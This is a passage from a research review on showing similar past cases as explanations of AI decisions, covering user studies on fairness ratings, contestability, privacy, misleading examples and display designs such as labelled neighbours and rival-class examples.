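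Sample size probably doesn't explain the contrast, since about 65 people rated each style in both studies. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and pay attention to the facts of the case instead. The first study is closer to the situation of most refused applicants, who see one explanation, while the second is closer to that of someone who applies to several lenders in a row.

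The second study also didn't include any decisions without an explanation, so it shows that a similar case looks worse than a counterfactual, which may only mean that people like counterfactuals. In interviews with 19 people, some praised explanations that showed the applicant what to change, and Claire's case doesn't show Sarah what to change.

*Who Made That Decision and Why?* reports a more favourable result. Participants thought decisions were less fair when they knew an AI had made them instead of a human, but explanations using similar cases or counterfactuals could narrow or even close this gap. The two results are compatible if a similar case is better than no explanation but worse than useful advice.

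Nobody in Binns and colleagues' studies had lost a loan or a promotion. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, without using a real model, and these varied in length and format.

### Twenty-two identical defendants

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared the same four styles using a real model, a logistic regression that added up weighted features to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The model was right about 67% of the time.

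The researchers trained one version of the model on the raw data and another on data they had altered to reduce racial bias. The weight for being African American fell from 0.177 in the first version to -0.036 in the second. They randomly assigned 160 crowdworkers to the eight combinations of style and version. Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six defendants, the raw-data model would have given a different answer if their race had been different but nothing else had changed.

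The explanation by similar case was more informative here than in the story of Claire. It gave the number of people in the training data who matched the defendant on every recorded feature, and what percentage of them had done what the model predicted. It described a single nearest neighbour only when nobody matched exactly.

Participants rated the biased model as less fair than the corrected one, and race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others. They distinguished these two kinds of prediction better with counterfactuals than with importance scores (p = 0.02). Similar cases may also have worked better than importance scores, but that result was borderline (p = 0.07).

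The counterfactuals could state that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. This lowered ratings only among participants who thought using race was unfair, and a third of participants thought it was fair or were neutral. The similar cases could reveal the problem only indirectly. The affected defendants were close to the model's borderline, so the share of matching people whose outcomes matched the prediction tended to be low. Participants could see from this that the evidence was weak, but they could not see any discrimination. An exact match had to be of the same race, so the display could not show what had happened to white defendants with the same record as a black defendant.

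Similar cases also received lower fairness ratings overall than importance scores (p = 0.06) and group statistics (p = 0.08). Both differences were borderline and appeared only after Dodge and colleagues adjusted for participants' attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race. This is weak evidence, with about 20 people in each combination, but the differences are in the same direction as in the study with four refusals.

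Some of the low ratings were deserved. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had done what the model predicted. For 24%, between 45% and 55% had. One participant objected that a defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. The objection is sound, because if 12 of the 22 reoffended, the true rate among such people could plausibly be from 35% to 73%.

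Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, shows people the AI's bias instead of leaving them to infer it. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, although the visual displays could make the tool significantly less usable.

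### Weak evidence or an unwelcome comparison?

A low fairness rating may show that people are thinking critically. One similar driver's accident is poor evidence about Sarah, and someone who calls the decision unfair for that reason has understood the explanation well. If so, an explanation that received higher ratings could be worse for applicants, because it would make a poorly supported decision look acceptable.

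But people may also dislike being compared with a stranger, even when the evidence is good. One of Binns and colleagues' participants thought a lender should look at the applicant's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Better data about those others would not have resolved this complaint. A participant in the reoffending study asked whether "anyone [is] really identical" once you consider more things about them, which could be an objection to the quality of the evidence or to the comparison itself.

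Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) offer the most direct evidence that people dislike such comparisons. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, they analysed a 2022 survey in which 698 people in the United States each read one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, and ranked six explanations. Two of the explanations described another person with the same outcome. The one that mentioned only the main causes came last on every measure, while the one that covered all the causes did somewhat better.

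In written comments, 14 people said they didn't like being compared with others, another 14 objected to comparisons with people similar to them, and 13 disliked comparisons of any kind. But 17 liked being compared with typical or similar people. Most participants didn't mention comparisons.

The rankings for the refused loan suggest that being compared with a stranger isn't the main problem, because a comparison with someone who had got the loan was among the most popular explanations, along with the counterfactual. That comparison may have been popular because it gives applicants an idea of what to change, which a comparison with another refused applicant can't do. People ranked their preferences in imagined situations, though, and Ahn and colleagues did not test whether anyone could recognise an unfair decision.

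An experiment could separate the two readings by keeping the comparison to a stranger and varying the strength of the evidence. Some participants would learn that one similar borrower defaulted, others that 12 of 22 did, and others that 1,800 of 2,000 did. Ratings should rise from the first group to the last if people are scrutinising the evidence, but stay low in all three if they dislike the comparison itself. The experiment should also include decisions known to be wrong, because useful scrutiny would lower the ratings of those decisions most. The evidence in Dodge and colleagues' display already varied in strength between defendants, but they don't report whether ratings varied with it.

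### Can an applicant contest a decision with one case?

People can think a decision is unfair without being able to overturn it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. It distinguishes this from recourse, which helps people get a better decision next time. An explanation such as "You would have got the loan with a higher income" is useful for recourse, but it doesn't suggest that the refusal was a mistake.

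Similar cases look more promising, since most people think a bank should treat similar applicants alike. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this principle is not enough to show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose Robert, the loan applicant from the first section, learns that the bank's model would approve someone almost identical to him. Even if the two should get the same answer, the mistake could be the other person's approval. Robert would have shown that the model makes an error somewhere near his case, but that wouldn't be enough to overturn his refusal. Small differences can also justify different decisions, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18 and legally able to borrow.

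Robert's actual table gives him even less. It shows three people who defaulted, so there isn't even an inconsistency for him to point to.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal:

- The bank has wrong information about the applicant, and the correct information would change the decision.
- The bank has overlooked something about the applicant that outweighs the recorded features.
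- Other models that are just as well supported by the data disagree about the applicant. If 7 of 20 such models would approve Robert and 13 would refuse him, a model picked at random from the set has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about him, whichever answer is right.

A similar case can help with the second kind by prompting the applicant to think of differences. Robert might look at James's file and realise that the bank doesn't know about a relative who has agreed to guarantee his loan. But Robert would then base his argument on the guarantee, and James's default would no longer matter much.

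A large set of cases can reveal a pattern that a single case can't. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that a refused applicant needs to be able to check her data, test changes to it and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart describes a case in which a US agency won a $365,000 settlement from a company whose hiring software had filtered out older applicants. The agency could show this only because it could examine the software's decisions across many applicants.

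Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those with a final result, people who had obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 disputes, and people who had obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that this gap doesn't show that obtaining evidence causes success, because people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Another limitation is that one researcher did all the coding.

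Explaining a decision and letting people contest it seem to affect different perceptions of fairness. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making*, a study of loan decisions with 267 participants, found that explanations improved ratings of how fairly the lender had informed applicants, while the chance to contest the decision improved ratings of the process. Adding a similar case to a refusal letter therefore probably wouldn't make up for the lack of an appeal.

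### The other person's privacy

To challenge the comparison with James, Robert would need to see details of James's finances. Changing James's name would do little to protect him, because a relative or colleague might recognise him from 18 facts in his credit file and learn that he defaulted. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that explanations by example can breach privacy when they reveal real records. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) illustrates the danger with influence functions, which return the training cases that most affected a prediction. Someone who submitted many invented applications to such a system could collect a different set of real records each time.

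A recent European case shows how the two interests can conflict. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula and her own values. The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

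The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, it could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This counterfactual explanation would not reveal anyone else's data. If a company believes that the required information includes other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

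Lenders could also replace the individual case with a count, as in the reoffending study. A count reveals less about each person and is better evidence than one default, but it can still reveal a person's outcome when few people match. If a lender reports that all three borrowers with a certain profile defaulted, anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of the three learns that the neighbour defaulted.

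## When does a similar case mislead?

A similar case misleads when it makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is. This can happen even if the program finds the nearest case correctly and displays it accurately. The two cases may be alike in ways that have nothing to do with the outcome, or the network may have matched them because of the same mistake that produced its answer. The old case may also have the wrong outcome on record, or an outcome that few similar cases share.

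### Alike on the surface

Suppose a bank's program compares loan applicants by age, income and trade. The applicant is a 40-year-old baker who earns 50 thousand a year and sells nearly all her bread to one hotel. The program retrieves a 41-year-old baker who earned 51 thousand, sold to several hundred walk-in customers, and repaid his loan. The archive also contains a 29-year-old software consultant who earned 90 thousand, nearly all of it from one client, and defaulted when that client left. The program rates the other baker as much more similar to the applicant, but the consultant's history is probably better evidence about her because she also depends on one customer.

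The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) explains why. It describes a case as objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An attribute belongs to one object (the borrower is 40), while a relation connects several (one customer supplies most of the income). Some relations connect other relations, as when the loss of a customer causes missed payments. In an analogy, the relations match even though the attributes may not. The atom was compared to the solar system because electrons were thought to circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, although a nucleus isn't hot or yellow. When only the attributes match, as with the two bakers, Gentner calls it a mere-appearance match. The outcome of the old case is a guide to the new one only if the new case has the relations that produced that outcome.

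People are poor at finding cases that match in this deeper way. In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, so the doctor has to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided. Some participants first read a story about a general whose army would set off mines if it marched down a single road. He captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. Only about 30% of these participants solved the medical puzzle without a hint, compared with about 75% once the experimenters suggested using the story. Many of them, then, remembered the story but didn't connect it with the puzzle on their own.

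Later experiments by Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus (1993) tested how people recall a similar case separately from how they judge it. New stories mostly reminded people of old ones with similar characters and objects. Yet when the same people rated how well one story supported conclusions about another, they gave more weight to shared causal structure. This is fairly good news for example-based explanations, because the program finds the case and the user only has to judge it. A loan officer who knew about the hotel and the walk-in customers could well dismiss the other baker as irrelevant.

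A loan officer can allow for a difference between two borrowers only if the officer knows about it. If the bank's records don't show how many customers a borrower has, neither the program nor the officer can take that into account. The officer also has to know that the difference matters. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser found in 1981 that physics novices grouped problems by the objects in them, such as inclined planes, while experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them.

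The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more radical objection in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Any two things share countless properties, so calling them similar is uninformative until one names the respects in which they are alike. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker might compare the bags by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and owner. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Once someone has named the respect, the word "similar" adds little, because one can say that both bags weigh 20 kilos.

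Medin, Goldstone and Gentner replied in 1993 that people's comparisons are less arbitrary than Goodman's point suggests, since the context and the act of comparing narrow down which respects count. That seems right about people, but it doesn't help much with an AI display. Training has fixed which respects count for the network, and the user doesn't know what they are. Someone who reads "similar to Robert" will supply their own, and as the prototype networks showed, these can differ from the network's. A display should therefore name the features on which the network matched the cases and show how much each one counted.

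### A good match for a wrong answer

When a network misclassifies a photograph, it has often given the photograph an embedding close to those of images from the wrong class. A program that searches the same embedding space for similar cases will then find images from that wrong class. The user sees an answer and three pictures that seem to confirm it, but the same error produced both.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) tested how such pictures affect people who know the subject. They recruited 136 people, mostly through birdwatching and conservation groups, to identify birds from photographs. Each participant named 12 birds alone, then named each again after seeing an image classifier's answer and an explanation. For 67 participants, the explanation was the three nearest training images, without their species names. The others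 read a generated description, such as "this is a bird with a yellow belly".

The classifier was right about six of the 12 birds. For half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, all three images in the explanation showed the species it had named. For the rest, at least two of the three showed other species. Morrison and colleagues call the first kind of explanation correct and the second incorrect. "Matching" and "mismatched" are clearer here, because a "correct" explanation of a wrong answer consists of three pictures of the wrong species.

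A quiz on six birds divided the participants into experts, who averaged 84%, and non-experts, who averaged 39%. When the classifier was wrong, experts who had been right at first kept their answer 57% of the time (an RSR of 0.57) if the images did not match the classifier's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did (p < 0.01). With written descriptions, experts resisted wrong advice about equally well whether or not the description fitted the named species. One sentence in the paper reverses the effect of the images, but the statistical model and the reported percentages both agree with the figures here.

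Experts therefore gave up a right answer seven times in ten when three consistent pictures supported a wrong one. Going by the reported accuracies, though, the experts who saw images identified only 46% of the birds correctly on their own. If they were equally accurate in each kind of case, the 29% and the 57% are each based on about 58 decisions.

There are far too few relevant decisions by non-experts to show whether matching images made them easier to mislead. Non-experts showed no significant difference, but those who saw images were right at first in only 25 of their 300 decisions (8%). If the classifier was wrong in about half of those 25 cases, it could have led the whole group to abandon only about 12 right answers.

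Another limitation is that everyone saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show how matching or mismatched images compare with advice alone. It shows only that matching images made wrong advice harder to resist than mismatched ones did. The bird study by Casolin and colleagues did include a group without explanations, and people who saw neighbours also gave up more of their right answers than that group did.

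A second paper, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), reports the same number of participants, the same split between experts and non-experts, and the same 57% and 29%. It is evidently a new analysis of the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication. It adds a questionnaire on whether people prefer to think in words or in pictures. Those who preferred words lost the most accuracy when the explanations were mismatched, whether these were images or text. This result comes from dividing 136 people into several small groups, and Spitzer and colleagues accept p-values of up to 0.1 as significant, so it is at best a lead for further work.

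A convincing example can also change how bad an error looks to people who still recognise it as one. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, ran three studies with a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. They found examples using a nearest-neighbour search that weighted each internal feature by how much it contributed to the network's answer. Participants judged right and wrong answers with or without the examples, and the share of errors varied between 3% and 60%.

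Examples did not change how people rated the right answers, but they made the wrong ones seem less wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found this effect on wrong answers in two experiments with 349 people. These experiments seem to be part of the same series.

People still recognised the wrong answers as wrong, but practically every adult can read digits, so the examples had little chance of persuading anyone otherwise. Kenny and colleagues report that trust in the network began to fall once 3% of its answers were wrong, and that examples did not improve it. So an example can make a particular mistake seem more excusable without improving people's opinion of the system.

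Similar cases may mislead partly because people find them persuasive, which is good only when the answer is right. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson describe an early experiment by Cunningham and colleagues that supported the idea that cases are convincing explanations.

### When the old case is itself wrong

Some archived cases have the wrong label. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. At that rate, three cases drawn at random would include at least one wrong label about 10% of the time. The risk is probably higher when the case being decided is borderline, because similar cases tend to be borderline too, and people mislabel those most often.

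A wrong label can both cause an error and appear to justify it. Suppose a clinic's archive contains a melanoma recorded as a harmless mole because nobody took a biopsy. A network trained on that archive may learn to classify similar lesions as harmless. When a patient arrives with a similar melanoma, the network classifies it as harmless, and the program displays the old case, with its label, as the reason. The two lesions do look alike, and the old case did contribute to the answer. A dermatologist might notice that the old lesion looks suspicious, but a general practitioner would probably accept the record.

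Suspicion of bad labels might also help explain why examples made people judge misread digits less harshly. Someone who sees a misread digit beside similar-looking training digits may suspect that the training digits were mislabelled and that the network applied those labels consistently. The answer is still wrong, but the error seems more reasonable. This is only a guess, which could be tested by comparing well-labelled examples with badly labelled ones. The same suspicion would help a developer find labels that need fixing.

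An accurate record can also mislead if the outcome depended on what people did at the time. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in 2015. Researchers had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, but only because they had gone straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a program explained a "low risk" prediction by showing a past patient with asthma, the doctor would see someone who recovered and might send the new patient home, even though the past patient had recovered because of intensive care. To avoid that mistake, the doctor would need to see the treatment alongside the outcome.

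### Two cases and a rate

Suppose an AI predicts that a patient has a disease and shows the doctor the two most similar past patients, both of whom had it. Of the 100 most similar patients on file, only 10 had the disease. After seeing the two cases, the doctor may well think the disease is likely, although the larger group suggests a risk of about 10%.

No explanation program draws its cases at random. If it searches only among patients with the predicted outcome, like the one behind Robert's table, its choice of cases is no evidence of how common the disease is. If the two patients had been drawn at random from the hundred, the probability that both had the disease would have been 10/100 × 9/99, or about 0.9%. A doctor who thought they had been picked this way would therefore have good reason to doubt that the rate was as low as 10%.

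Even a fair sample of two cases is very weak evidence of how common an outcome is. If both cases have the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 16% to 100%. If 10 out of 100 cases have it, the interval runs from about 5% to 18%.

But the larger group isn't necessarily the better guide, because its members are less similar to the patient on average. Both columns below fit the example.

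| Most similar patients counted | With the disease, if cases are scattered | With the disease, if cases are concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, the two patients on the screen are mostly a coincidence, and a sensible estimate of the risk would be 10% to 30%. In the last column, the disease is common among patients who closely resemble this one and absent among those further away. The risk may then be well over half, and the 10% would be the misleading figure. A doctor could tell these situations apart by seeing counts at several distances, but not by seeing only the two cases, which look the same in both.

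People often fail to discount an unrepresentative case even after a warning. In one experiment (Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, 1980), participants watched an interview with a man they took to be a prison guard, who came across as either humane or brutal. Some were told that he was typical of the guards at his prison, and others that he was highly unusual. The interview affected their opinions of prison guards in general, and the warning made little difference. This suggests that a note saying "this case may not be typical" would help less than showing the counts, although the experiment did not involve AI.

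### Doctors and the patients they remember

Doctors also compare patients with earlier ones, and research on their diagnoses shows that this can help or mislead them. In *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) had residents (doctors training as specialists) and general practitioners diagnose skin disorders. The participants did better on cases that resembled one they had seen earlier in the same setting. A similar-looking case helped them more than a different-looking case of the same disease, so the benefit didn't come only from having the disease in mind. The effect also appeared after a two-week delay, and it was much the same whether participants gave a quick first impression or argued for alternatives before choosing.

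The resemblance helped in that study, but a doctor who relies on resemblance to an earlier case when the two share a diagnosis will presumably also rely on it when they don't. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, had already found that the particular examples used to teach diagnostic rules in dermatology substantially biased later accuracy. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts kept making mistakes on slides that residents found relatively easy, which they attribute to confusion with similar earlier cases.

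Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, gave medical residents cases that looked like ones they had recently seen but had a different diagnosis. Second-year residents tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis, and according to a summary by the trade publication Health Imaging, one earlier case was enough to cause this. Psychologists call this error availability bias, which means judging something likely because it comes easily to mind. Reviewing the findings in a structured way tended to correct it.

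A larger trial suggests who is at risk. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) had 91 second-year residents in Brazil spend two hours practising how to tell similar diseases apart. Half practised on diseases that cause jaundice and half on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. A week later, each resident read a case of either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, hidden among unrelated cases. They then diagnosed six new cases, three resembling hepatitis and three resembling inflammatory bowel disease, though none was either.

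Residents who hadn't practised on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.24 out of 1 on cases that resembled the one they had just read, and 0.41 on the others. Those who had practised scored 0.40 on the similar cases and 0.36 on the others, so the earlier case did them no measurable harm. Knowing which findings separate the diseases apparently protected them. General courses on avoiding bias, which Mamede and colleagues review, have mostly failed to reduce errors.

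A similar earlier case doesn't always mislead. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, found no significant overall bias among 62 residents in Rotterdam (p = 0.43). Residents who knew fewer of the diseases' distinguishing features tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis (p = 0.06), while those who knew more did not. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a similar experiment in which 117 residents also showed no significant bias.

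These findings apply only partly to AI displays. A remembered patient can influence a doctor without the doctor noticing, but a doctor can inspect a case on a screen, which should make it easier to reject. But the case also appears to have the system's endorsement, because the system chose it. The doctor has never met the patient on the screen, but that probably doesn't matter much. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents scored lower on cases that resembled a disease they had read about on Wikipedia six hours earlier (0.56, against 0.70 for other cases).

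The experiments on bias differ from real retrieval programs mainly in how the earlier cases were chosen. The researchers always picked a case with the wrong diagnosis, whereas a good program will usually find one with the right diagnosis, and its resemblance to the new case should then help, as it did for Brooks and colleagues. The medical research is therefore a guide to what happens on the minority of occasions when the program retrieves a case of the wrong disease. It also suggests that these errors will do most harm to users who can't name the features that distinguish the two diseases.

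### When a poor match is a warning

Some evidence suggests that users easily spot a bad match and then question the AI's answer. In Morrison and colleagues' study, experts kept their right answers about twice as often with mismatched images as with matching ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people notice a visual mismatch more readily than a subtle error in a text, and that experts in particular rely on recognising patterns and become suspicious when a pattern breaks.

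However, the result may not show that experts notice when the examples are a poor match for the photograph. By the researchers' count, the images failed to fit the pictured bird in only 40% of the cases where the classifier was wrong and the explanation mismatched. In most of the others, the images presumably showed the bird's true species. In one example, the classifier called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, and all three neighbours were Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already answered "Tennessee warbler" would have seen three pictures supporting that answer, which is useful but different from noticing a poor match.

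Mismatched images also made people reject good advice. When the classifier was right and the participant had been wrong, non-experts switched to the right answer 26 percentage points less often with mismatched images than with matching ones (p = 0.01). For experts, the gap was 16 points (p = 0.10). Across right and wrong advice together, non-experts' final answers were correct for 36.7% of the birds with mismatched images and 49.3% with matching ones.

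A warning like this is useful only if mismatches are more common when the AI is wrong. They weren't in the experiment, because the researchers paired mismatched images equally often with right and wrong answers, but they probably would be in real use. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and mismatched examples accompany 9 of its right answers and 5 of its 10 wrong ones. The AI is then wrong in about 6% of cases without a mismatch (5 of 86) and 36% of cases with one (5 of 14). A mismatch is therefore a strong reason to look again, but the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. A user who rejected every mismatched answer would reject 9 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones.

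Users must also be able to see the mismatch, which requires knowing what normal variation looks like. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed this with 96 English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland. The participants judged a small neural network's labels for two sets of handwritten digits, the familiar ones (1, 2, 3) and those of Kannada, an Indian language. They had a reference picture of each digit, and every label came with the three nearest neighbours from the training data. The network had mislabelled 9 of the 21 digits in each set.

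| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels recognised as right | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong labels (5 = correct) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong labels (5 = most helpful) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time spent on right labels | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

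With unfamiliar Kannada digits, people missed more than half of the errors while looking at examples that could have revealed the mistakes. They spent longer on the wrong labels than on the right ones, so they may have noticed something odd, but they couldn't tell whether they were seeing a different digit or the same digit in another person's handwriting. They also rated the examples as slightly more helpful for these errors than for the errors in familiar digits, most of which they caught.

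Ford and Keane's experiment shows that the same kind of display gives much less protection to people who don't know the material. This fits the finding that lay people could see that the neighbours had the wrong colours for lorikeets but not for dog breeds. Ford and Keane also conclude that examples did not improve people's ability to spot errors in the unfamiliar digits, but their experiment can't show this because nobody judged the digits without examples.

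Finally, the examples can't reveal a mismatch if the program picks them only from the predicted class. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, the program searched all the species, so the three neighbours could belong to a species other than the predicted one. But the images had no names on them, so a non-expert could easily have mistaken three Tennessee warblers for the orange-crowned warbler the classifier had named.

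## Which ways of showing cases make users question the AI?

The most promising displays show a case that gives users a reason to doubt the AI's answer, such as a past case the AI got wrong or a case from another class. However, people who question the AI more often usually also reject more of its good advice. Each design has been tested in only one or two experiments, mostly with small image classifiers, so designers should treat the results as promising but unproven and test the displays with the people who will use the system.

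### Labels and the AI's record

Two studies from earlier sections suggest that labels on the shown cases protect users, since a label can reveal that the AI failed on a similar case. In 2023, Chen and colleagues showed people two neighbours with their true labels and the AI's predictions, and people caught more errors than with feature-based explanations. In 2024, Casolin and colleagues showed two neighbours without labels or predictions, and people abandoned more correct answers than with no explanation.

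However, the two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared neighbours with different things. People who saw unlabelled birds kept 79.3% of their right answers when given wrong advice, more than people who saw labelled neighbours did for incomes (50.0%) or biographies (75.0%). Unlabelled neighbours look bad because people given no explanation kept 88.8%, and the 2023 study had no such group. Both studies did compare neighbours with feature-based explanations. Neighbours were ahead by 7 points for incomes and 34 for biographies, and behind by 4 for birds, a gap small enough to be chance.

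Labels were also far from the only difference.

| | Labelled neighbours (2023) | Unlabelled neighbours (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26, most of them experienced with machine learning | 274 students, crowdworkers and others |
| Task | Incomes and professions | Bird species |
| Thinking aloud | Yes | No |
| First answer | Given in an earlier round | Given just before the advice, and still available |

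The difference in the last row affects the scores directly. In the 2023 study, people often did not recognise the cases when they saw them again with the AI's advice. Someone who was unsure could change a right answer for reasons unrelated to the AI, which would still lower the RSR. In the bird study, people could look back at the answer they had just given, which makes it easier to keep that answer.

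Casolin and colleagues wonder whether examples would have worked so well in the 2023 study if participants had not had to think aloud. Thinking aloud can't be the whole explanation, because the same participants also did it with feature-based explanations and still followed wrong advice. But comparing two biographies takes more effort than scanning coloured words, so thinking aloud may have helped more with examples.

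Labels also probably would not have helped users spot the AI's errors in the bird display. The AI was wrong about five of the 12 photographs, and for four of those five, both neighbours belonged to the species it had named, so their true labels would have supported the wrong answer. Among the seven photographs it got right, one had a neighbour from another species. A mismatch between label and answer would therefore have given users almost no indication of whether the AI was wrong. In the income and biography tasks, by contrast, two misjudged neighbours appeared only when the AI's advice was wrong.

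Before building anything, developers can check whether labels will help users tell good advice from bad. They need to run the AI on cases it has never seen, retrieve each case's neighbours, and count how often the neighbours' labels or the AI's past errors on them give reason to doubt its answer, separately for right and wrong answers. If the rate is about the same for both, labels will not help.

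*Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) offers a closer comparison with the bird study. Its 100 online participants also identified birds, answered before they saw the AI's advice, and did not think aloud. The task had four classes of black bird, and half of the advice was wrong. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other also saw two random pictures from the class the AI had named and the two most similar pictures from its second most probable class, each labelled with its class.

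| | AI's answer only | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| RAIR | 57.8% | 66.0% |

Compared with advice alone, RSR rose by about 10 points here, whereas it had fallen by about 10 with unlabelled neighbours. RAIR rose too. Neither rise is statistically significant, and a rough 95% interval for the change in RSR runs from a 2-point fall to a 21-point rise. This display also added a rival class as well as labels. Labels may plausibly make users more critical, but nobody has shown that labels alone do so.

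### Cases for rival answers

A user who sees only examples of Caspian terns may not know that several other terns look much the same. Adding examples of those species gives the user alternatives to the AI's answer.

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports an early test with 1,150 players of Quick, Draw!, an online game in which a neural network guesses what people are drawing. "Normative" explanations showed other people's drawings of what the player had meant to draw. "Comparative" explanations showed similar drawings from other classes. When the network failed, players who saw normative examples felt that they understood it better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinion of the network, possibly because they exposed its limitations.

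That counts against comparative examples as a way to make people like a system, but it may make them useful for getting people to question it. The game could not test this because the players knew what they had drawn, so they could not be misled about the right answer and had no decision to make.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested rival examples on people who did have to decide. PCNN stands for probable-class nearest neighbours. The method leaves an existing image classifier unchanged and works as follows:

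1. The classifier gives every species a probability, and the program takes the ten most probable species.
2. For each of them, it finds the training photograph whose embedding is closest to that of the new photograph.
3. A second network, the comparator, looks at the new photograph beside each of these ten neighbours and scores from 0 to 1 how likely the two are to show the same species.
4. The program multiplies each species' probability by its comparator score, and the species with the highest product becomes the answer.

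Suppose the classifier gives the Caspian tern a probability of 0.5 and the elegant tern 0.3. If the comparator scores their neighbours at 0.2 and 0.9, multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.10 and 0.27, and the answer changes to elegant tern. For the best bird classifier in the study, the right species was among the ten most probable about 98.6% of the time, so the comparator could nearly always select it.

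This raised that classifier's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The gains were smaller for cars (89.7% to 91.1%) and dog breeds (85.8% to 86.3%). The comparator needed training on difficult pairs, in which the two photographs looked alike but showed different species. When Nguyen and colleagues instead ranked the candidate birds by embedding similarity alone, accuracy fell to 60.2%. The embedding normally used to select nearest neighbours is evidently poor at separating the last few candidates, which is the distinction a user most needs to see.

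The explanation is partly faithful because the neighbours affect the answer through the comparator, but it doesn't show how the classifier chose its ten candidates. The method is also slow, taking about 65 seconds for 1,000 photographs, compared with 9 seconds for the classifier alone.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 60 lay people at their institution for the user study. Each person saw 30 bird photographs, drawn from equal-sized pools of correctly and incorrectly labelled ones, and judged whether the system's label was right. Of the 60, 33 were shown five examples from the predicted species, and the other 27 were shown one example from each of the five most probable species.

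| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People rejected more than twice as many wrong labels when they saw the rivals. They also rejected more right labels, so part of the change was general suspicion. But they also got better at telling right labels from wrong ones. On these figures, d′, a standard measure of this ability that separates it from general suspicion, rises from about 0.58 to 0.82. A d′ of 0 would mean that people accept right and wrong labels equally often.

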